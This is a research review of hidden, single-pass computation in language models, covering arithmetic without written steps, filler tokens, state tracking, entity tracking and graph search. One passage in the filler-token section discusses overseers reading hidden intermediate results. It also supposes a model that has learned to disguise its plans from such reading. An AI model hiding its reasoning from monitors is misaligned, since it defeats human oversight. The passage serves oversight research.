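GPT-4 could not reliably multiply even three-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time when the prompt gave it no written working to imitate. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports that its direct answers were right for 4% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers and for none with five-digit numbers. When it wrote out the steps, it got 77% of the four-digit problems and 44% of the five-digit problems right.

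A model can get a multiplication problem wrong and still give the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit is closely related to their first digits, so a model can get both right by a shortcut. Researchers therefore count an answer as correct only if every digit is right.

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, each paired with its answer and no written steps. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. They took this as evidence that transformers match patterns from their training instead of learning the procedure, and suggested that the architecture might be inherently limited on such tasks.

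### Training that removes the written steps

Deng and colleagues taught much smaller models to multiply without writing out the steps. They first trained a model to write the steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They then deleted the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until the model gave the answer immediately after the question.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. When trained only on questions and answers, it got 29% of multiplications right for pairs of four-digit numbers and 1% for pairs of five-digit numbers. When training included written steps and gradually removed them, it got 99% right for pairs of nine-digit numbers, where the removed steps were typically 246 tokens long. It wrote each answer one digit at a time, starting from the last digit, so it could spread the calculation over up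 to 18 forward passes. For pairs of 11-digit numbers, it still needed some of the written steps.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an earlier method, which trained models to imitate the internal activations of a model that writes its steps. With this method, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96% accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers, while the 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10%. The paper suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. But the gradual method later got GPT-2 Small to 95% on the same task, so 12 layers were enough, and the model hadn't learned to use them under the earlier method.

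Gradually removing the written steps helped less with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. It raised the direct accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open model, from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% when the model wrote out its steps. Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, improved only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written steps. GPT-4 scored 44% directly and 91% with written steps. Models may find it harder to learn to solve word problems without writing out the steps because each problem needs its own sequence of operations, while long multiplication always follows the same procedure.

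### Why ordinary training misses the method

Bai and colleagues found that the smallest network that could learn four-digit multiplication with the gradual method had two layers. It got every test problem right. When trained only on questions and answers, the same network got less than 1% of the problems right, even though about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network trained this way did no better.

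With ordinary training, the network soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between, which depend on many products and on carries from the columns to their right. Training made no further progress on these digits, although a network of that size could compute them.

At each input token, the successful network used attention in its first layer to pick out pairs of digits, and stored information about their product in that token's vector. To write a digit of the answer, it used attention in the second layer to collect the products for that digit's column and those needed for the carry. The network had therefore done much of the parallel work before it wrote anything.

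To confirm their explanation, Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer network that also had to predict, at each digit, the column's total including the carry (tₖ in the formula above). It reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. The earlier training had lacked a signal for the intermediate results, and extra layers had not made up for that. Scale can also help. Deng and colleagues list MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, as reaching 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit ones without a chain of thought.

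### Scores of more recent models

By 2026, several general-purpose models could multiply four-digit numbers directly. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on 1,000 such products and on 1,000 nested expressions with five to seven operations. They repeated each test with filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Eight of the models scored as follows:

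| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit products | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
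| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

A nested expression can take fewer serial steps than it has operations. In ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, a network can do the addition and find the remainder at the same time, so the four operations take three steps. An expression with seven operations takes between three and seven steps, depending on where the brackets are.

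GPT-5.5 scored so far above the other models on nested arithmetic that its result may not come from direct answers alone. Baherwani and colleagues switched reasoning off through OpenRouter but could not control how each provider ran its model. They present the scores as evidence of how filler affects each model, not as a ranking. The provider can affect the score even for an open model. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the products right through OpenRouter but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

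Discarding responses that contain written reasoning can also inflate a score, because models write reasoning more often on harder problems and only the easier ones remain. When Opus 4.5 had to produce the filler itself, it added reasoning in about 60% of responses to the nested expressions and got 67% of the rest right. When the researchers prevented this by writing the word "Answer:" for it, accuracy fell to 57–58%. Users can't write the start of a reply for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its responses with filler, so its apparent improvement from 62% to 92% is hard to interpret.

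Models may also have memorised the answers to competition problems. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80–90% of problems from several well-known sources without written reasoning. Its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which suggests that it had seen the answers. He therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, a US contest for middle-school pupils. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these without written reasoning and 91% with it. Many of the problems need little beyond basic algebra, so a model with this score might still fail most harder competition problems. Researchers have also estimated how long people would need to solve the problems that models can answer without written reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues cite one of these estimates.

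### Filler adds width but no depth

A row of dots after a question gives the network extra vectors in every layer. These vectors can use information from the question, and the vector that produces the answer can use their results. But the next token is only another dot, so none of these results can return to the first layer. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares filler to making the layers larger and a chain of thought to adding more layers.

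Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this extra width on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a simple version, the model gets a list of two-digit entries and must decide whether it contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A list of 12 entries contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third entry in the next, and the final token then checks whether any dot has found one. A four-layer model with 34 million parameters learned to solve such puzzles perfectly with dots. Without dots, it did poorly on the longer lists even after five times as many training steps.

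No realistic number of dots removes the limit on depth. Pfau and colleagues explain that a circuit of constant depth can still do the same computation as the transformer if the number of dots grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a stronger result for a simplified kind of transformer. To determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s using dots alone, this transformer needs a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length, whereas the number of meaningful written steps only has to grow in proportion to the length.

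Filler can still help with serial problems if individual steps contain parallel work. A comment on the LessWrong post gives the example of a step that a network can't normally complete within three layers but could if it spread the work over many dots, which would leave more layers for the next step.

### From no benefit to a clear one

In the first tests on commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Pfau and colleagues cite two such tests from 2023, one by Lanham and colleagues and the other in Sachan's post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*. Filler was also hard to learn to use. Pfau and colleagues' model succeeded only after training on written solutions that split 3SUM into independent parts. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, was not enough. Pfau and colleagues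 thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but left open whether larger ones would.

Later models did benefit from filler, without any special training. On Greenblatt's competition problems, counting to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt had the same effect, and for weaker models it usually worked better than filler. The oldest model to improve measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler, but very large amounts often lowered it again.

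### What the network stores at the dots

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used the logit lens to look for hidden steps in a small model trained on 3SUM with filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did the same in two large open models that had no such training, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks was a chain of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x is 51 and y is 2x − 21. The model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 before it reaches 164.

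Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The extra vectors from the filler may have made the individual operations faster or more reliable. They can't have let the model do all the operations at once, because each operation needs the result of the one before.

Without filler, the intermediate results became readable at the answer's position, with later results in deeper layers. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared at similar depths but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result became readable just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over many positions than like a hidden chain of thought, which is what the theory predicts.

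They also asked for sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, often both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, which means the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

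The researchers tested whether answers depended on what the network had stored at the dots by copying this information from one question into a second. They used questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", paired so that both added the same number to different facts. On average, copying moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The second question was still in the prompt, so the model could partly make up for the wrong information at the dots.

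In sums of two facts, copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was most often readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

An overseer could use the same method to read hidden calculations. Brauer and colleagues took the 50 words and numbers that the logit lens picked up most strongly at the dots and gave them to another language model, which was not shown the question. It identified the intermediate results for 82–94% of correctly answered questions. But these results were all numbers or names, and the models had no incentive to hide them. A plan or an intention would probably be harder to read, especially in a model that had learned to disguise it.

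### Extra computation or a prompt cue

Apart from any extra computation it allows, filler such as a line of numbers might help by suggesting that the question deserves a careful answer. To check this, Greenblatt varied how the prompt described the filler to Opus 4.5, and it made almost no difference. Baherwani and colleagues removed the description altogether. With the word "pause" repeated as filler, Opus 4.5 got 80.8% of four-digit products right without the description and 80.7% with it.

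The effect of the filler's position is stronger evidence that filler does more than cue the model to be careful. Such a cue should help at least somewhat before or after the question, but the model can use filler to work on the question only if the filler comes after it. When Baherwani and colleagues put filler before the question, Opus 4.5 scored 73.4%, close to the 71.8% it scored without filler. Brauer and colleagues also found no benefit from filler before the question on their tasks.

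Filler improved at least one model's score for a reason other than extra work on the question. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B, an open model, got 57.3% of products right, and 60.9% when counting was added as filler. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked attention from the filler tokens to everything before them, so the model could not have used those tokens to work on the question. The score was still 60.7%. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or the answer's position in the text.

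Filler can also disrupt a model. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to about zero because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Changes in accuracy with filler therefore don't directly measure extra computation. The evidence for such computation is strongest in open models such as DeepSeek V3, where researchers can transplant the stored information and see the answer change. For Opus 4.5, researchers have only the model's answers, and the most informative result is that filler helped only when it came after the question.

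## Tracking a state through a sequence of updates

In a street game, a performer hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. In a simple state-tracking problem based on this game, a language model reads a list of the swaps and must immediately say where the ball is.

Stories, programs and conversations require state tracking too. Mozer and colleagues point out that a model can play a number-guessing game without choosing a number, as long as its replies stay consistent. To keep them consistent, it has to track which numbers its earlier replies still allow.

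Lists of swaps avoid some of the problems with questions about facts. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so a failure can't be due to a missing fact. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answer, because four cups allow six different swaps, which gives nearly 1.7 million possible lists of eight swaps.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose four cups stand in positions 1 to 4, with the ball under the cup in position 1. The performer makes eight swaps: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–3, 2–4, 1–2, 1–4 and 2–3.

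The obvious method is to follow the ball. The first three swaps take it to positions 2, 3 and 4. The fourth doesn't affect it. The next three take it to 2, 1 and 4, and the last leaves it there. This takes eight serial steps, and a network that worked this way would need at least one layer per swap.

A network can also combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where the ball is. Swapping 1–2 and then 2–3 moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1 and the cup in 3 to 2, and the cup in 4 doesn't move. The table shows this as 3-1-2-4, the new positions of the cups that started in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4.

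| Round | Combined swaps and their results |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 3-1-2-4; swaps 3–4: 3-2-4-1; swaps 5–6: 2-4-3-1; swaps 7–8: 4-3-2-1 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 4-3-2-1; swaps 5–8: 3-1-2-4 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 4-2-1-3 |

Each result in rounds 2 and 3 combines two neighbouring results from the round before. For example, swaps 1–2 take a cup from position 1 to position 3, and swaps 3–4 take it from 3 to 4, so all four swaps take it from 1 to 4. The last row shows that the cup that starts in position 1 ends up in position 4, as before.

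As with adding numbers in pairs, a thousand swaps would take only ten rounds. Unlike pairwise addition, this method increases the total work, because the network has to follow all four cups before it can identify the one that matters. The example takes 28 lookups instead of eight, but the lookups within a round can happen at the same time.

### When order matters

Regrouping swaps, like regrouping the numbers in a sum, doesn't change the result, but reordering swaps can. Swapping 1–2 and then 2–3 takes the ball from position 1 to position 3, but making the same swaps in the opposite order takes it to position 2.

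Many other updates are easier to track. If a button switches a light between on and off, the final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even. If one button always turns the light on and another always turns it off, only the last press matters. In both cases, a network can find the final state without computing the intermediate ones.

Even rearrangements of three items have a shortcut of this kind, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* If three cups sit at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement either rotates the triangle or flips it over. A rotation before a flip has the same effect as the opposite rotation after it. A network can therefore count the flips, add up the rotations with the right signs, and get the final arrangement from the two totals. In principle, a fixed number of layers is enough for this, however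 many rearrangements there are.

Five is the smallest number of items for which rearrangements can't be broken down into simple counts like these. In 1986, Barrington showed how to convert many other problems, such as simulating any machine with a finite number of states, into tracking rearrangements of five items. If a model with a fixed number of layers could track five items through lists of any length, it could solve all of those problems too. Most complexity theorists doubt this is possible, though nobody has proved it impossible.

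A fixed number of layers can still be enough for lists of realistic length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describe constructions that combine neighbouring updates in rounds, much as in the table. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer network could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million updates. The number of layers therefore doesn't explain a failure after three or four swaps.

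### What small models learn

To find out which method networks learn, Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three items, and another million for five items. They trained small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to give the arrangement after every rearrangement. The input contained only the rearrangements, not the models' earlier answers, so the models had to compute each answer in a single forward pass.

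Most of the experiments used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. The models learned to track sequences up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. A 12-layer network can't apply a hundred updates at one per layer, so these models must have combined updates in some way.

The researchers trained probes to read the current arrangement from each layer. The length of the sequences a model had finished should grow by one with each layer if it applied one update per layer, and double with each layer if it combined neighbouring updates. The probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits doubling.

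Activation patching gave the same result. The researchers changed the first update in a sequence and restored the original activations for a prefix of the sequence. The prefix they had to restore to bring back the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth. They found no sign that any model applied updates one by one, and no model that relied entirely on the counting shortcut for three items.

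Some models did learn part of a shortcut. They first computed whether the whole sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined neighbouring updates to choose among the rest. These models generally did less well on longer sequences. They could still compute whether the number of swaps was odd or even at lengths where they no longer gave the right arrangement.

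Model size had little effect on which method a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training examples could change which one a model learned. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to combine neighbours, while those trained from scratch tended to use the odd-even shortcut. Li and colleagues could also make models more likely to learn the shortcut by first training them to answer only the odd-even question.

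These models were trained on a single task, with the correct arrangement supplied after every update. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network also succeeded once its training included intermediate results. Ordinary text rarely states the position of every object after every event, so a general-purpose model may never learn to combine updates this way. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

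### Losing track after two or three swaps

General-purpose models do much worse. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks with up to ten updates. In one task, three people standing in a line swap places, and the question is whether one of them is to the left or right of another. In another, three people swap what they are holding. The third has three rooms with lights and five switches. Each experiment used 50 simulated sequences, with a question after every update.

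Without a request for reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored as follows:

| Updates | People in a line | Objects in hands | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 54% | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 38% | 92% |
| 4 | 56% | 38% | 86% |
| 5 | 66% | 32% | 88% |
| Random guess | 50% | 33% | 50% |

With only 50 sequences, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the rises and falls after the second update could be due to chance. On both swapping tasks, the model scored at or near the guessing rate after three updates. When the researchers asked it to reason in writing, it scored 72–90% on the line task after one to ten updates, so it understood the rules.

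The lights task doesn't require the model to follow a chain, although it looks like the others, because each switch turns certain lights on or off regardless of their current state. The model only has to find the last press that affected the room and look up what that switch does. This probably explains why the model still got 88% right after five presses.

GPT-4o scored 90–100% on all three tasks for every number of updates tested, even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. These scores don't show what it can do in one forward pass, because the prompts didn't prevent written reasoning and GPT-4o seems to have used it anyway. Rezaee and colleagues found that without a request for reasoning, its responses grew longer as the number of updates increased, with a correlation of 0.85, only slightly below the 0.91 with a request. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.35 without the request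 and 0.79 with it. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o reasons in writing whether or not it is asked to.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports a stricter test, using problems with four letters in four boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps. In the direct condition, the models had to output only the answer line, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. They had to give the whole arrangement, so a random guess would be right one time in 24 (about 4.2%).

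For two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 58% in the 14-billion version. Xin did not test three swaps. For four or more, the 12 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models that could do the task reasonably well in writing averaged 4.1%. But one of them, the 14-billion version of Qwen3, got 99.7% of the 24-swap problems right when it wrote down the arrangement after each swap.

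The models could have beaten 4.1% without tracking any letter. Every list had an even number of swaps, which can reach only 12 of the 24 arrangements from a given start, so guessing among those 12 would score about 8%. The models evidently did not use even this odd-even shortcut, which some of Li and colleagues' small networks had learned.

When the models did write out their steps, the larger ones relied almost completely on what they had written. Xin replaced one arrangement in a partial solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. Qwen3 14B carried on from the wrong arrangement in nearly every case, and no model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time. The original list of swaps was still in the prompt, but these models can't work out the state again from that list without writing.

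A newer model can track about one more swap. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested Gemma 4 26B on stories in which three to five objects swap places. For questions about where an object moved by the last swap ended up, the model's immediate answers were always right after one swap and right 88–94% of the time after two. After three or four swaps, accuracy was 40–75%, depending on the number of objects and swaps. These results are not directly comparable with Xin's, because finding one object is easier than giving a whole arrangement.

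The model could always report what the last swap was, so it still had access to the text. When the prompt included the correct current locations, it answered 83–100% of the location questions correctly. The failure therefore came from updating the state. In most of the stories with three or more swaps, the model also misplaced objects that had never moved, although it only had to look up where they started.

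A 12-layer network can learn to track about a hundred rearrangements. Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers but tracks far fewer, probably because it never learned to combine swaps efficiently during training. It also needs some of its layers to understand the English sentences first, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Updates that name the object

Language models can handle more updates when the text names the object they have to find. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a task in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes a series of operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

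Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a version of this task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one operation on it, 74% after two and 57% after seven. Accuracy falls much more slowly than in the swapping tasks, where "Person A swaps hands with Person B" doesn't mention the apple that A is holding, so the model has to work out from earlier swaps what is being exchanged. An instruction to move the apple to Box 1 gives the apple's new location regardless of what happened to it before.

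A model could solve the box task by updating a list of all seven boxes as it reads. To look for such a list, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vector of the last word before the answer, which could contain information from the whole text. Some probes predicted which box each object was in. In CodeLlama 13B, they were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Other probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and their accuracy was close to 90%.

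The 90% figure overstates the second result, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question and a probe can often be right by answering no. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their predicted objects were correct. Still, probes at the earlier operations did much worse. They found 29% of the objects in the box that the operation changed, and only 13% of their predicted objects were correct. This suggests that the model works out a box's contents mainly once the question names that box. However, the network may store the contents of the other boxes in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss.

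If the model applied the operations in order once it reached the question, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers and the final state in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order in CodeLlama 13B or Llama 3.1 70B. Both models seem to gather the relevant operations in parallel. They suggest that their result differs from Li and colleagues' because the operations in their task name the objects, so a model has less need to combine updates step by step.

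### Failures that the method predicts

If a model gathers operations in parallel, it needs a way to leave out objects that the text says were removed. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama 13B marks a removed object in the vector of the object's name, which makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. When they erased this mark, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information from the vector of the box number had no such effect.

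In the original task, this shortcut always gives the right result because no object appears in two boxes. The researchers predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models left out an object they should have named:

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
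| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The situation with two pills is the best test because the correct answer is clear. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a reasonable reader might assume that the writer had the wrong box number. In the two-pill examples, the larger model still left out the remaining pill more than a quarter of the time.

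Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed when the text put an object back, so it must use some information about the order of the operations, or at least give more weight to later ones. In both models, erasing the mark repaired 73–74% of the failures with two pills. But it repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the returned peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the peach came back after it was removed.

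### Counting and a running total

Models seem to carry a running state forward in some tasks. Dai and Fan also gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as a comma-separated row of the letter "a", and asked how many there were. Each item is an update that adds one to the total. The median model counted correctly up to about 50 items, and the best up to 627. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond each model's limit.

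Fifty is far more than three or four swaps, but the updates in counting are all the same and their order doesn't matter. Written reasoning also didn't help with counting as it does with swaps. Across 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in the counting limit was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that a note such as "20 so far" helps little when the items are identical, because nothing in the string shows where the model stopped. Without reasoning, models that could count further could also track objects through longer lists of swaps. With reasoning on, their tracking improved severalfold.

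To see whether the models keep a running count, the researchers ran two strings of different lengths through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They took the vectors at the last eight items of the first string, from layer 8 upwards, and inserted them at the end of the second. They then added more items and asked for the total. In 10 of 13 cases, the model gave the first string's count plus the number of new items, although the text contained a different number of items. Inserting vectors from only the last four items had no effect, so the count seems to be spread over several positions.

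The same kind of transplant changed where a model placed objects in the swapping task, even though the model could still read the text correctly. This suggests that some of the state is already present before the question arrives, unlike the results for the boxes. The results may differ because a model can find most of a box's contents by looking for the box's number, but it can't find a total by looking for the item that mentions it.

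### File locks and outdated notes

An AI agent working on files may have to track changes as it acts. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agent sees at the start which files are locked. Up to three times in an episode, it is then told in a message that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked.

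Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files. When it could reason before each command, the rate was 1.4–2.3%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4–4.8% with it. Each file changed state at most three times, and the agent only had to know whether the number of changes was odd or even.

These errors can't all come from a failure to track the locks, because an agent that acts immediately may have the correct state in its prompt and still fail to apply the rule. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agents an accurate table of every file's lock and location, but this did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning. Neither did replacing the reasoning with dots.

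Keeping earlier notes in the prompt helped agents that didn't reason, as long as the notes were still correct. The researchers selected 75 cases in which a note said that a file was unlocked, and added a message that its lock had changed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases with its notes in the prompt, but in only 10 without them. Reasoning before the command made the agent respond more to the change, but it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed at least once before that message. When the researchers reran the test with labels showing when each change had happened, the number of errors fell from 26 to 13.

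## Finding a path when the number of lookahead steps is fixed

A model that tracks swapped cups works through events in the order they happened, but in planning, the right first step depends on what comes several steps later. Lookahead depth is the number of steps ahead a model has to consider, and researchers can set it exactly in puzzles about finding a path through a graph.

Picture a star-shaped graph with node 7 at its centre. Three branches lead away from it, and each is a chain of three nodes: 2–9–4, 5–1–8 and 3–6–10. The prompt lists the nine connections in random order:

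9–4, 7–3, 5–1, 7–2, 6–10, 1–8, 2–9, 7–5, 3–6

It then asks for the first node on the way from 7 to 8. Node 7 connects to 2, 5 and 3, but these connections don't show which of the three leads to 8. Node 8 appears in only one pair, 1–8. The other pair containing 1 is 5–1, and the other pair containing 5 is 7–5, which leads back to the start, so the answer is 5.

A model could also follow all three branches outwards at once until one reaches 8. This takes about as many sequential steps as tracing back, but three times as much computation. Tracing back is simpler because it never requires a choice. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about trees in general, where a node can have several children but only one parent.

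Xu and colleagues count this example as three steps, one for each node on the branch. Finding the answer takes only two lookups, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5. The third confirms that 5 is next to the start, and a model trained only on three-node branches can skip it. A reported depth of seven may therefore mean six lookups in a row.

### Failure with branches of one length

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced star graphs to test a suspicion that next-token training can't teach a model to plan. They asked for the whole path, which is 7, 5, 1, 8 in the example. During training, the model predicts each node from the correct earlier nodes. Once it has the 5, it only needs to find the pair 5–1 and copy the 1, so only the first node after the start requires looking ahead.

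The researchers call this kind of copying the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its trainer's body language. They trained a small transformer, a larger one (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of a single shape. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 49% of the time with two branches, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten, which is no better than choosing a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

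GPT-2 Large could do the individual lookups. It got more than 99% of paths right when trained to write them backwards from the target, which makes each step a simple copy. The cheat can't be the only obstacle, because the model still scored at the guessing rate when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to give just the first node, which leaves nothing to copy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the first node is hard to learn because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method. Suppose the model has to learn five steps, each with ten possible operations. There are 100,000 combinations, and if only the right one does better than guessing, nothing guides training towards it. If the model could learn the steps one at a time, training would have to try at most 50 operations. The argument is informal, and they list exceptions. The search is easy when the path is short, because there are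 few combinations, or when the model tends to repeat the same operation, which is all a star graph requires.

### Success with easier problems in the mix

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, reported nearly the opposite result. They trained a tiny six-layer transformer to name the next node on a path through graphs of many shapes, with up to 41 nodes. The training problems covered lookahead depths from 1 to 20 equally, and they designed the graphs so that simple rules of thumb would not work. After 883 million examples, the model was nearly perfect on new graphs at every depth.

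Performance depended heavily on the mix of lookahead depths in the training data. Randomly generated graphs mostly need one or two steps of lookahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on graphs that needed five. A model trained on depths up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

To learn how the model reached such depths with six layers, Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations its answers depended on. At each node, the model seems to store a list of the nodes reachable from it. In the example, an early layer could record at node 5 that 1 is reachable, and at node 1 that 8 is. The next layer can merge the two lists and record at node 5 that 8 is reachable. The distance covered can double with every layer, as it does when a network combines swaps in pairs, so five rounds of merging could cover 32 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026)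 proves that lookahead can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but for a network whose weights are set by design. Its proof that training can find a search method applies to models that write out their search.

Saparov and colleagues' model had advantages that ordinary language models lack. It could attend in both directions along the list of connections, and it was trained on thousands of times as many graphs as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models. Training also became unreliable as the graphs grew. With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer examples.

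In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund showed that a transformer can solve star graphs in principle, and that one whose attention runs in both directions can learn to do so in some settings. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he trained an ordinary eight-layer, left-to-right transformer on up to 100 million new graphs. When all the branches were the same length, it failed even on the smallest graph he tried, which had two branches of four nodes.

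The same kind of model learned small star graphs after any of several changes to the training. For example, Frydenlund mixed branches of different lengths, or let the target lie anywhere on a branch instead of only at the end. If the target in the example is 1 instead of 8, the model needs only one lookup to find the 5, and it can build on that when the target is further away. The Clever Hans cheat is still possible after either change. Frydenlund concludes that the models had failed because their training lacked smaller versions of the problem, and that Saparov and colleagues had included such versions by mixing depths.

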